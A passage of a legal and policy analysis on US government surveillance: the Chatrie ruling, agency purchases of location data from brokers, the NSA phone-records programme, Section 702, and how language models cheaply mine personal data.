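| Call records (numbers dialled) | Clearly not | *Smith* is still good law |
| Phone location history | Clearly protected | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*; emergencies can excuse the lack of a warrant |
| Browsing and search history | Open | Kagan's reasoning favours protection; Alito says the third-party doctrine covers searches |
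| AI chat logs | Open | They resemble emails and documents, but the Court has not ruled on them |
| Licence-plate scans | Open | Cameras watch public roads, but a network of them can reconstruct a person's movements |

Commentators disagree about how far *Chatrie* reaches. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that it consigns the third-party doctrine "to the dustbin" for many digital services. On their reading, protection depends on whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to have it. The law firm WilmerHale is more cautious in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*. It expects courts to protect more of what people store online, but stresses that this is a prediction and that *Miller* and *Smith* survive. WilmerHale's reading seems better, since Kagan distinguished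 those cases and did not overrule them.

AI chat logs are among the open cases. They can be as revealing as a diary, and users may well think of them as their own, so they resemble the emails, documents and photographs that Kagan gave as examples of private material. A government lawyer could reply that a person who types a question to a chatbot wants the company's system to read it. *Smith* partly supports this, because Blackmun treated automatic switching equipment as the modern counterpart of a human operator. But *Smith* was about dialed phone numbers, and a chat log is all content, so the argument for protection looks stronger. A harder case is what Laperruque and Ringrose call a reverse AI prompt search, in which the police ask a company to identify everyone who typed a certain kind of prompt. Even if that counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, *Chatrie* leaves unclear what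 a valid warrant for it would look like.

Licence-plate scans may be harder to protect, because Kagan emphasized that the car in *Knotts* had stayed on public roads. Laperruque and Ringrose think it would be illogical to require a warrant for tracking people inside a church or clinic while letting the government freely record everyone who goes in and out. Their argument is reasonable, particularly where there are enough cameras to follow a car all day, but the Court has not adopted it.

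Another uncertainty affects the Pentagon more than the police. Kagan stated the warrant requirement for officials searching for evidence of a crime and did not address the national security question that Roberts had left open. An intelligence agency could accept that getting phone location data is a search but argue that, for its purposes, the search is reasonable without a warrant.

Much of the argument about AI contracts dates from the months before *Chatrie*, including the first commentary on Hegseth's memo, OpenAI's Pentagon deal and GSA's March draft. The Supreme Court had then protected phone location records covering a week or more but had not ruled on shorter periods. Commentary that treats records for shorter periods as available without a warrant is now out of date, at least for ordinary police work. The ruling also changed what existing all-lawful-use terms allow, without any amendment,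 because "lawful" now excludes some demands for data that the government could previously defend.

The ruling gave less protection to the protesters in the city square. If an agency ordered an app company to identify the 8,000 phones there, that would be a search, and the agency would generally need a warrant for a criminal investigation. But the agency in that example bought its records from a data broker, and the Court did not decide whether the same rule applies to purchased data.

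## May an agency buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to get?

Federal agencies have bought phone location data without warrants for years, and no court has directly decided whether the Fourth Amendment allows it. No federal statute clearly forbids the practice, and bills to end it have not become law. An agency with an all-lawful-use term can therefore argue that it may lawfully buy the records of everyone in the city square and run them through an AI model.

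### From a weather app to an analyst's screen

Suppose one of the 8,000 phones belongs to a woman who lets a weather app use her location. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways a data broker can obtain that location. One is to pay the app's developer to include a software development kit, a small package of code that sends the phone's position to the broker. Some of these kits can collect the position even when the app is not open.

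The other way for a broker to get the data is through an advertising exchange. When the app has ad space to fill, the exchange holds an automatic auction that takes milliseconds. It sends the bidders a description of the phone, which may include its GPS coordinates and its advertising identifier, a string of letters and numbers that lets advertisers recognise the same phone across apps. The losing bidders get this description too, so a broker can collect the data by taking part in auctions, without dealing with the app's developer.

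Brokers also buy from one another. Gravy Analytics pooled location data from many suppliers, and its subsidiary Venntel sold it to government customers. Venntel advertised coverage of more than 250 million devices and 15 billion location points a day. Babel Street, which reportedly drew on Venntel's data, sold a search tool called Locate X. An analyst draws a boundary on a map, picks a period, and sees which phones were recorded there. The analyst can then trace each phone's movements over the weeks or months before and after.

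The police did something similar with the geofence in *Chatrie*, but they had to go to a magistrate first, and Google made them narrow their request. Locate X has neither check. In October 2024, the news site Krebs on Security reported that a privacy company's investigator had obtained trial access to it. The investigator picked out phones in a New Jersey courthouse car park reserved for jurors and tracked one to a home address. *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that local police departments buy such data, as well as federal agencies.

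### Why the privacy statutes do not cover brokers

The main federal statute on communications data held by companies is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part of it, the Stored Communications Act, generally bars phone companies, email services and similar providers from giving customers' records to the government without a warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the record. Bowman and Dwyer (2026) explain in slides posted on the California Privacy Protection Agency's website that the Act applies to defined categories of provider. A broker selling location data falls outside those categories because it doesn't carry calls or store email for subscribers. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the Act doesn't cover app developers either.

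The Act restricts what a company it covers may give an agency, but the company can sell some of the same data to a broker, who can then sell it to the agency. The Brennan Center describes such data as "effectively laundered through a middleman". Congress probably did not choose this result. There was no large market in personal data in 1986, and Congress has not updated the Act to address the one that developed later.

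### Does paying for the data avoid the Fourth Amendment?

The government's main argument is that a sale is voluntary. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* held that getting phone location data is a search, but in both cases the police had used legal orders that the companies had to obey. A broker can refuse to sell. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so a broker does not violate it by collecting and selling data on its own account. Courts have long let the police accept evidence that a private person chose to hand over. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended FBI purchases on related grounds in March 2026, saying "The key words are commercially available," TechSpot reported. On this view, the FBI should not need a warrant to buy data that an advertiser can buy.

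Jake Laperruque compared these purchases to police officers who have no warrant and pay a landlord $100 for the spare key to a tenant's home. The landlord acts voluntarily, but the officers invade the tenant's privacy. The comparison assumes that location records are like a home, whereas *Miller* treated a customer's bank records as belonging to the bank. *Chatrie* makes that assumption much easier to defend. Under that ruling, people do not give up their privacy just by using ordinary phone services, so Laperruque and Ringrose argue that it makes little sense for the government's payment to decide the matter. They also think the case for protection may be stronger for purchased data than in *Chatrie*, because people who install a torch or prayer app do not expect it to sell their location data, while Google's users had at least switched Location History on.

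Parts of *Chatrie* do help the government. Kagan and Gorsuch both relied on features of Location History that a broker's file lacks. People don't keep a broker's file as a personal journal, and a broker has little reason to let them edit or delete their records. A judge who wanted to limit the ruling to compulsory demands could cite these differences.

Cotton's argument depends on the public being able to buy what agencies buy. Venntel offered its tools to government bodies and their contractors, so a private citizen could not necessarily have bought them. Most people also have little idea that this market exists, so its existence is a poor guide to how much privacy they can reasonably expect.

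Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) makes a different argument in an internal legal memo, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained in heavily redacted form. By the ACLU's account, ICE claimed that purchased data differs from the records in *Carpenter* because it comes with advertising identifiers instead of names or phone numbers. This argument is weak. A phone's location more or less identifies its owner if the phone is at one address every night and another every working day. A 2013 study of 1.5 million people found that four points in space and time could single out 95% of them, and some companies sell lists that match advertising identifiers to names and home addresses. In *Chatrie*, Google's first batch of data had no names attached either, yet the Supreme Court told the Fourth Circuit to examine the warrant at that step as well. The Court would have had little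 reason to do so if nameless location data fell outside the Fourth Amendment.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, has a better argument. According to Szymanski, a US Army lawyer, the DIA reasoned that *Carpenter* applied only to law enforcement and did not stop intelligence agencies from buying commercial data. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* settled the national security question. But this argument doesn't cover an FBI agent investigating an ordinary robbery, because that is law enforcement.

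After *Chatrie*, the police have a fairly weak case for buying location data that they would need a warrant to demand, while intelligence agencies have a somewhat better one. Some of these purchases are also too broad for any warrant to authorise. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, told NPR that bulk purchases give the government the kind of data "you would never get a warrant for".

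A ruling may still take years. Courts usually decide such questions when a defendant asks them to exclude evidence, and defendants can do that only if they know where the evidence came from. Locate X's terms, as publicly reported, forbade customers to use its data as the basis for a warrant or to cite it in court documents. An agent could identify a suspect with Locate X and then rebuild the case from interviews and public records, without the defence learning how it began. Even a challenge that reached court would be slow, given that the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the police obtained the warrant.

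### What the agencies have bought

The most detailed account from a military agency is a memo that the DIA sent to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, on 15 January 2021. According to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021), the DIA paid another agency to buy phone location data from around the world. The data wasn't separated by country, so the DIA filtered the US points into a separate database. Its analysts had received permission to search that database five times in two and a half years, and searched it without warrants. Searches needed approval from the agency's general counsel, oversight office and senior leadership, according to Biometric Update.

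The DIA ran only five searches, and the approvals it required restricted searching but not collection. Before it ran them, it had already collected the movements of a great many people in the United States whom it had no reason to suspect. The approvals were also the agency's own rules, which it could relax.

Wyden then asked which other parts of the Pentagon bought such data. Vice reported that one reply was that each component was responsible for making sure it followed the law. The Pentagon refused his request in May 2021 to release unclassified details. In January 2024, Wyden published a letter in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic surveillance agency, confirmed that it bought Americans' internet metadata (Wyden, 2024). These records show which computers connected to each other but not what they exchanged. The Pentagon cleared the information for release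 only after Wyden held up the nomination of the NSA's next director.

US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X for missions overseas. By early 2021, the technology news site Motherboard had also reported that the military was buying location data from Muslim prayer and dating apps. It is unclear whether the prayer-app data came through Locate X. Wyden and other senators cited Motherboard's report in a 2026 letter to the Pentagon. They objected partly because the same market can reveal the movements of American troops to an adversary.

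Law enforcement and immigration agencies have spent more, as far as public records show. The table lists contracts for which Resch reports a value.

| Buyer | Purchase | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Venntel location data, 2019 and 2020 | More than $2 million |
| CBP | Babel Street subscription, 2020 | Nearly $3 million |
| Secret Service | Babel Street, 12 months from 2019 | More than $600,000 |
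| FBI | 5,000 licences for Babel X, which searches social media and other open sources, 2022 | Up to $27 million |
| Iowa Air National Guard (132d Wing) | One year of Locate X | Just over $35,000 |
| ICE | PenLink tools, including the phone-tracking product Webloc, autumn 2025 | $2.3 million |

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in September 2023 that CBP had logged more than 55,000 queries of two location databases over two fiscal years, and that ICE had logged more than 16,000 queries of a single supplier's data in one year. The inspector general also found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had not followed the department's privacy policies, partly because they lacked approved privacy assessments. One CBP employee had used location data to track coworkers.

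CBP said it ended its contract after fiscal year 2023, and ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data. Less than two years later, ICE signed the PenLink contract. No statute had changed, so nothing prevented ICE from starting again with another supplier.

The FBI has reversed its public position too. On 18 March 2026, Wyden asked its director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. According to FedScoop (2026), Patel answered that the FBI "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information in a way consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The Washington Times (2026) took this as confirmation that the FBI buys location data, contrary to what Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, had told Congress in 2023. Patel is probably right about the Act, but his assurance offers little protection because the Act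 leaves brokers free to sell the data.

### What the intelligence agencies' advisers conceded

By then, outside advisers to the intelligence agencies had accepted many of the critics' factual claims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies, had asked them to study commercially available information, the government's name for data that anyone can buy. They delivered their report (ODNI, 2022) in January 2022, and ODNI released a partly declassified version in June 2023.

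The advisers wrote that data on "nearly everyone" is now for sale. They considered it as sensitive as information that agencies could once get, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a particular reason. They added that it is often possible to identify the people in supposedly anonymous data, which undermines ICE's argument about identifiers. CBS News reported that they gave the example of finding out who attends protests or takes part in certain religious activities.

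The advisers also rejected the reasoning Cotton later relied on. The agencies' rules treated information as less sensitive if the public could get it, but the advisers concluded that public availability is "no longer a good proxy" for low sensitivity. They pointed out that the police generally need a warrant to get one person's persistent location from a phone company, while the same type of information about millions of Americans is openly for sale. Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data* quotes their warning that unlimited access to this information could increase the agencies' power in ways that "may exceed our constitutional traditions".

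These were judgments about policy. The advisers did not attempt an independent legal analysis, so their report is not an admission that any purchase was illegal. They also did not want the purchases to stop, because they thought the data had clear intelligence value and that losing access to some of it would put the United States at a disadvantage to its adversaries.

The agencies could not easily weigh those benefits against the risks, because they did not know how much data they had bought or what they were doing with it. Baumohl (2023), of the privacy group EPIC, noted that they also had no common position on what *Carpenter* required. Two agencies with identical AI contracts could therefore have disagreed about whether the same purchase was lawful.

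### What the 2024 framework requires

ODNI published a policy framework in May 2024 and later replaced it with a signed memorandum, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). The memorandum sets extra rules for "sensitive" purchased data. A dataset is sensitive if it contains a substantial volume of personal information about US persons (mainly citizens and lawful permanent residents). It is also sensitive if it contains more than a minimal amount of data on matters such as their religion, health or politics, or on activities that reveal people's daily patterns or their exercise of rights such as peaceful assembly. The location records from the protest would almost certainly count as sensitive.

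Before buying such a dataset, an agency has to:

- establish that it needs the data for an authorised purpose, and have its lawyers confirm that it has the legal authority
- assess the risks to privacy, and whether filtering or masking the data would still meet the need
- decide that the likely value outweighs the risks it cannot reduce
- get approval from the head of the agency or a senior delegate, and record the reasons.

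In an emergency, the agency can buy first and complete these steps promptly afterwards. It must also consider extra safeguards, such as limiting who can search the data or requiring written justification before anyone searches it for a known US person. It reports its purchases to ODNI every year, and ODNI must publish a report every two years.

This process is more demanding than the one the advisers found in 2022, but the executive branch makes every decision, and no step involves a judge or requires probable cause. The memorandum does prohibit agencies from buying data to disadvantage people because of their religion or ethnicity, or to act against someone "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights. The word "solely" allows an agency to act if it also has another reason, so one that wanted to profile the protesters because it feared violence at their next march could probably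 comply if a senior official approved it in writing.

The framework also leaves out many buyers, including CBP and ICE. It covers intelligence agencies such as the DIA and NSA, the intelligence branches of the armed services, and the intelligence arms of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. ODNI issued its first public report in September 2026, with statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that the report has widened the transparency gap between intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, and that Congress should require the same openness from both.

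The framework still appears to be in force. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (7 May 2026) implements it for that service's intelligence work, and ODNI's September report restated its terms. ODNI still lists it online in *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums*, although the page carries a notice that intelligence policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". A director of national intelligence could withdraw it without asking Congress or a court. The agencies could then keep buying the same data under their older guidelines, with fewer people required to approve the purchases.

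## How did the bulk collection of phone records come to count as lawful?

From late 2001 to November 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of a large share of phone calls in the United States. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. This was bulk collection because the agency collected the records first and searched them for suspects afterwards. Government lawyers defended the programme as lawful throughout, though they changed their legal theory. In 2015, the first appeals court to rule on the programme decided that the statute the government was then relying on did not allow it.

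### A president's order and one lawyer's memos

President George W. Bush authorised the programme in October 2001, along with the interception of some international calls and emails. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required a court order for electronic surveillance inside the country, and Bush did not seek one. He relied on the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions other agencies treat as binding. John Yoo, a lawyer there, argued in a series of memos that the president's constitutional powers permitted the surveillance whatever FISA required. The programme was already running when Yoo drafted his first opinion explicitly on its legality, which Consortium News dates to 2 November.

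Congress later required a review by the Intelligence Community inspectors general (2009), the internal watchdogs of five agencies. They called the White House's dependence on Yoo, a single lower-level lawyer, "extraordinary and inappropriate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*, and found that most of his superiors did not know about the programme. Customers could not challenge it because they did not know about it either. The National Security Archive was still suing for the legal justifications in 2009, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). The Justice Department eventually revoked the 2001 memos. Jake Laperruque (2026) points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that for years before that, the memos were the law as far as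 executive branch staff were concerned.

The first serious challenge came from inside the government. In early 2004, Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that part of the programme lacked an adequate legal basis. Bush renewed it on 11 March without the Justice Department's approval, and senior officials prepared to resign. According to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten, some officials threatened to leave without knowing what the programme was, because they assumed it must be very bad. The main dispute was over internet metadata. Bush suspended its bulk collection for some months, but the bulk collection of phone records continued.

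The March 2004 order also redefined "acquire." Bush's earlier orders had let the NSA acquire metadata only in certain cases, such as when one party to the call was abroad, but the agency was also taking records of purely domestic calls. The new order, since declassified, stated that the NSA acquired a record only when it searched for and retrieved it, so most of the records it held did not yet count as acquired. The order also stated that this had been the meaning all along.

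### Section 215 and the secret court

In May 2006, the government began relying on a statute, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, to collect the phone records. Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) to order a business to produce "tangible things" if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant because analysts needed a complete set to find a suspect's unknown contacts. The court agreed and renewed its orders about every 90 days.

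This was an improvement on Yoo's memos, because the chief justice chooses the FISA court's members from among ordinary federal judges. The judges also let analysts search the records only with a phone number that the NSA reasonably suspected was linked to a listed terrorist group, and they required the NSA to delete records after five years. In 2012 the NSA searched with fewer than 300 numbers.

The conditions were looser than that figure suggests. An analyst could trace a number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If everyone in the chain had called 100 different people, one search would reach about a million. The NSA also broke the rules. In 2009 it admitted that it had been checking each day's new records against an alert list of nearly 18,000 numbers, most of which had never met the standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned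 effectively". He learned of the breach only because the government reported it.

The phone companies were the only outsiders who could contest the orders, but they had to keep the orders secret and had little reason to fight for customers who would never find out. Judge Claire Eagan of the FISA court noted in August 2013 that no company had ever challenged an order. A customer who suspected surveillance had to prove it before suing. Early in 2013, plaintiffs including a magazine challenged a related law, the 2008 act behind Section 702, and the Supreme Court turned them away. According to The Nation's *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping*, the government argued that they lacked standing (the right to sue, which requires an actual or imminent injury).

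Judges also issue ordinary search warrants without hearing from the suspect, as defenders of the secret procedure can fairly point out. But after the police carry out an ordinary search, a defendant can ask a court to exclude what they found. Hardly anyone whose phone records the NSA held could do that.

### From the 2013 disclosure to *Moalin*

In June 2013, the Guardian published a FISA court order that required a Verizon company to hand over all its call records every day. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the order. Verizon's customers could now show that the government had their records.

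Three months later, the FISA court released an opinion by Judge Eagan that upheld the programme. She relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 ruling on dialled numbers. The ACLU's *FISA Court Releases Opinion Justifying NSA Call Records Program* calls the opinion a document "cobbled together over the last few weeks" to justify a seven-year-old secret decision.

A group of outside experts appointed by President Barack Obama found no evidence that officials had abused the NSA's powers to target domestic political activity. But in January 2014, three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board could not identify any investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

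The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could sue. In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the programme went beyond what Section 215 allowed. The judges thought records had to be relevant to a particular investigation, whereas the government was building a store for investigations that might come later. The government also argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The court rejected this argument because Congress could hardly have endorsed an interpretation that the public and many of its members did not know about. The judges left the constitutional question open and did not order the NSA to stop.

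Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under it and left the records with the phone companies, but allowed six months for the change. The government asked the FISA court for permission to resume bulk collection in the meantime. The Second Circuit had just found the collection unlawful, but Judge Michael Mosman granted the request, writing that the Second Circuit's decisions did not bind his court and that he disagreed with this one. The NSA therefore had a valid court order for bulk collection during the programme's last months.

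In 2020, the Ninth Circuit held in a criminal appeal, *United States v. Moalin*, that the bulk collection of phone records had violated FISA and might well have been unconstitutional. A jury had convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, and three other men over $10,900 sent to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. FISA requires the government to notify people when it uses FISA-derived evidence against them in court, as the Federal Judicial Center explains. Prosecutors had told Moalin about a wiretap, but he learned about the phone records only after his trial, when officials defending the programme cited his case as a success. The court still upheld the convictions because it found that the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence. The judges added that the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance to the case.

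If a supplier had asked in 2010 whether this programme was a "lawful use", the answer would have been a confident yes, and the NSA could have produced a court order to support it. That answer changed only in 2015, after a leak and a lawsuit. This is a problem for any contract that relies on the law as it stands when the customer acts.

### What the official definitions permit

The USA FREEDOM Act left the government with other ways to amass large amounts of data. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence gathering that FISA does not cover, especially abroad. According to Laperruque, programmes based on the order have gathered data on millions of people. The order lets agencies collect and keep information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general approves. The Pentagon's procedures are in Defense Department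 Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, and a separate annex covers the NSA's signals intelligence.

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies compel internet and phone companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their content. The FISA court approved the procedures once a year and did not review individual targets.

| Term | Official meaning | Consequence |
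|---|---|---|
| Collection | Since 2016, the Pentagon has collected information once it receives it. Under its 1982 rules, it had collected electronic data only after processing it into intelligible form. | Before 2016, an agency could store raw data without having "collected" it |
| Targeting | Under Section 702, aiming at a foreigner abroad, usually through an email address or phone number. Agencies may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reaching a particular person in the US. | The agency also gets messages from Americans who write to the target |
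| Incidental | In the manual, US-person information that the agency did not deliberately seek, even if it expected to get it | A very large and predictable intake can still be incidental |
| Query | Under Section 702, using a search term to retrieve stored communications of or concerning US persons | Searching by an American's name does not count as targeting that person |

In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "not wittingly". The older meaning of "collection" may explain his answer, since he later compared collecting to taking a book off a library shelf and opening it. But he also said he had not thought of Section 215. The 2016 manual moved the definition much closer to ordinary English for most Pentagon intelligence work, so Astral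 Codex Ten is out of date there when it presents the narrow meaning as the government's current one.

The manual's term "incidental" covers even information the agency fully expected to receive. Laperruque gives the example of the Muslim prayer app whose location data the military bought. It had 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military got the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

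### One email, searched by name

Suppose one of the protesters from the city square, a graduate student named Anna, emails a chemist in Istanbul about his research and mentions that she was at the protest. The NSA has targeted the chemist's account under Section 702 because it expects to learn about a foreign weapons programme. It doesn't need to suspect him of any crime.

The email company hands over the chemist's messages, including Anna's email. Nobody targeted her, so the acquisition is incidental. Minimisation rules limit how long agencies may keep her email and when they may share her name, but they do not require anyone to delete the email on arrival. If the FBI has its own national security investigation of the chemist, it can get a copy.

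A year later, an FBI agent types Anna's name into the database. The agent needs a reason to think the search will find foreign intelligence. A 2024 law also requires the agent to record that reason and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. No judge is involved. The agent then reads what she wrote about the protest. The agent would generally have needed a warrant to get the same email from Anna's own account in a criminal investigation.

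The government argues that it acquired the email lawfully and may look at what it already has, as a detective may reread a case file. According to Laperruque, it has long maintained that only the original targeting and collection count as "surveillance". The weakness in this argument is that the government did not need a warrant to collect the email because it was targeting a foreigner abroad, but when the agent types Anna's name, the government is targeting her.

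Courts disagree about whether searching messages collected under Section 702 requires a warrant. Agents read a US resident's emails collected this way and charged the man, Agron Hasbajrami, with supporting a terrorist organisation (EFF 2023). The Second Circuit held in 2019 that querying the collected data might be a separate Fourth Amendment search. In December 2024, the trial judge, LaShann DeArcy Hall, agreed with Hasbajrami that acquiring his messages inadvertently "does not automatically permit" a warrantless search through them (quoted by the Cato Institute), but she declined to exclude the evidence. The FISA court, which approves the query rules, has rejected the argument for a warrant, according to Brookings.

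### Section 702 after June 2026

The case for Section 702 is much stronger than the case for collecting phone records in bulk. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The privacy board that found so little value in the phone records judged Section 702 valuable in 2014 and 2023, though in 2023 a majority also wanted the FISA court to approve searches for information about Americans. ODNI (2025) stresses that the court appointed outside advisers before approving the 2025 procedures, found the procedures consistent with the Fourth Amendment, and noted that recent reforms "seem to be improving" the FBI's compliance.

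The number of searches has also fallen. The FBI ran about 3.1 million searches related to US persons in 2017, according to The Intercept (2019). *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) gives the latest figure as 7,413, up from 5,518 a year earlier. Part of the long-term fall reflects changes in how the FBI counts searches.

The recent figures are also incomplete because of another dispute over a definition. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that FBI staff were using a "filtering" tool to find Americans' messages, and that the FBI did not count these searches as queries. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), staff therefore did not record their reasons or get approval, and nobody audited the searches. The department reported that it had shut the tool down in early 2025. According to press reports,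 the FBI then used a similar tool, and the NSA and CIA had their own.

On 17 March 2026, the FISA court approved the programme for another year but raised concerns about these tools, according to one person familiar with the ruling cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Wyden (2026) wrote to fellow senators that the opinion describes "serious abuses". The USA FREEDOM Act requires the government to review significant FISA court opinions for release, partly to prevent another secret reading of a statute. But the administration missed the September deadline, according to Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026). It was still withholding the opinion on 29 October, when Laperruque criticised the secrecy in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA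 Surveillance?* (2026).

Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Collection continues because, by law, existing court authorisations and orders to companies remain in effect until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply and that the FISA court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The current authorisation runs until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate FISA court order for each target whose communications it wants from American companies. Each order will require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

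Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump officials urge renewal of warrantless spying law* reports that the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director have asked Congress to renew the law. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives. Wyden and others are insisting on reforms, such as requiring a warrant for searches like the one for Anna's email.

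In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorising surveillance to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. Unless Congress or a court stepped in, the legality of that surveillance would depend, as it did in 2001, on the legal opinions the president's own lawyers were willing to write.

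## What does AI change about searching data the government already holds?

An agency that holds records on a million people still has to read them to learn much, and until recently that took human analysts. Language models can now do much of the reading for a few cents per person. US law restricts how agencies get data more than what they do with it afterwards, so agencies can now afford a lot of new surveillance without breaking any law.

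### Privacy that depended on cost

The argument that the high cost of surveillance protected privacy goes back at least to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to Antoine Jones's Jeep without a valid warrant and followed its movements for four weeks. All nine justices thought this was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical act of attaching the device, but five justices wrote or joined separate opinions about the tracking itself.

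Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. A cheap tracking device removed that limit, and Congress and most states had passed no law to replace it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the government can store the records and "efficiently mine them for information years into the future". She would have asked whether people expect the government to combine their movements in a way that lets it learn their politics, religion and sexual habits more or less at will.

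Her question relies on the mosaic theory, the idea that many harmless facts together can reveal a private one. A neighbour who sees a woman walk into a pharmacy learns almost nothing. Someone with a month's record of her movements might also see four visits to a fertility clinic and one to a divorce lawyer. Kerr (2012) pointed out in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that the theory changed how judges decide what counts as a search. They had always assessed each step of an investigation separately, but the concurring justices assessed the steps as a whole.

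Judge David Sentelle had rejected the theory when the case was in the appeals court. He reasoned, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that a driver has zero expectation of privacy on the highway, and "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". But a single sighting reveals a little, and two linked sightings can reveal something that neither does alone. Scalia's objection is harder to answer. If four weeks of tracking is too long, he asked, what about two days for someone suspected of selling stolen electronics, or six months for a suspected terrorist? In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), Steven Bellovin describes how he and three colleagues tried to locate the threshold with machine learning. *Chatrie* has since made the threshold less important for phone location, because Kagan declined to set any minimum.

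The worry in the Pentagon dispute is that AI makes records easy to read, much as GPS trackers made them easy to gather. As Astral Codex Ten notes, nobody could look through a month of everyone's text messages for mentions of a certain dissident, and a keyword search would miss any message that left out the dissident's name. A language model could find those messages too, and could use what it read to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that an agency that lets AI analyse massive amounts of purchased data may end up "in effect, engaging in mass surveillance" (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

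Legal rules also limit some searches of data the government already holds. The FISA court limited which phone numbers NSA analysts could look up, for example, and Section 702 has rules on queries. But those rules cover particular databases. For much of the remaining data, the main obstacle was that reading it took too long. An all-lawful-use term keeps any legal limits, but it does not preserve a limit that existed only because analysts were expensive.

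### What a model can work out from ordinary posts

GPT-4 inferred that someone lived in Melbourne from an online complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre the city is known for. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Beyond Memorization*. They tested how well nine models could guess eight traits, including age, location, income and relationship status, from 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. When the researchers used a commercial tool to remove places, names and dates, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with no places in it.

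The task was easier because the researchers chose forums likely to reveal personal details and took the correct answers from their own reading of the profiles. The test therefore covered only traits that a careful person could infer. The more important result is how quickly and cheaply GPT-4 did the work. It took under half an hour and cost about $20, while the researchers spent 112 hours labelling the profiles.

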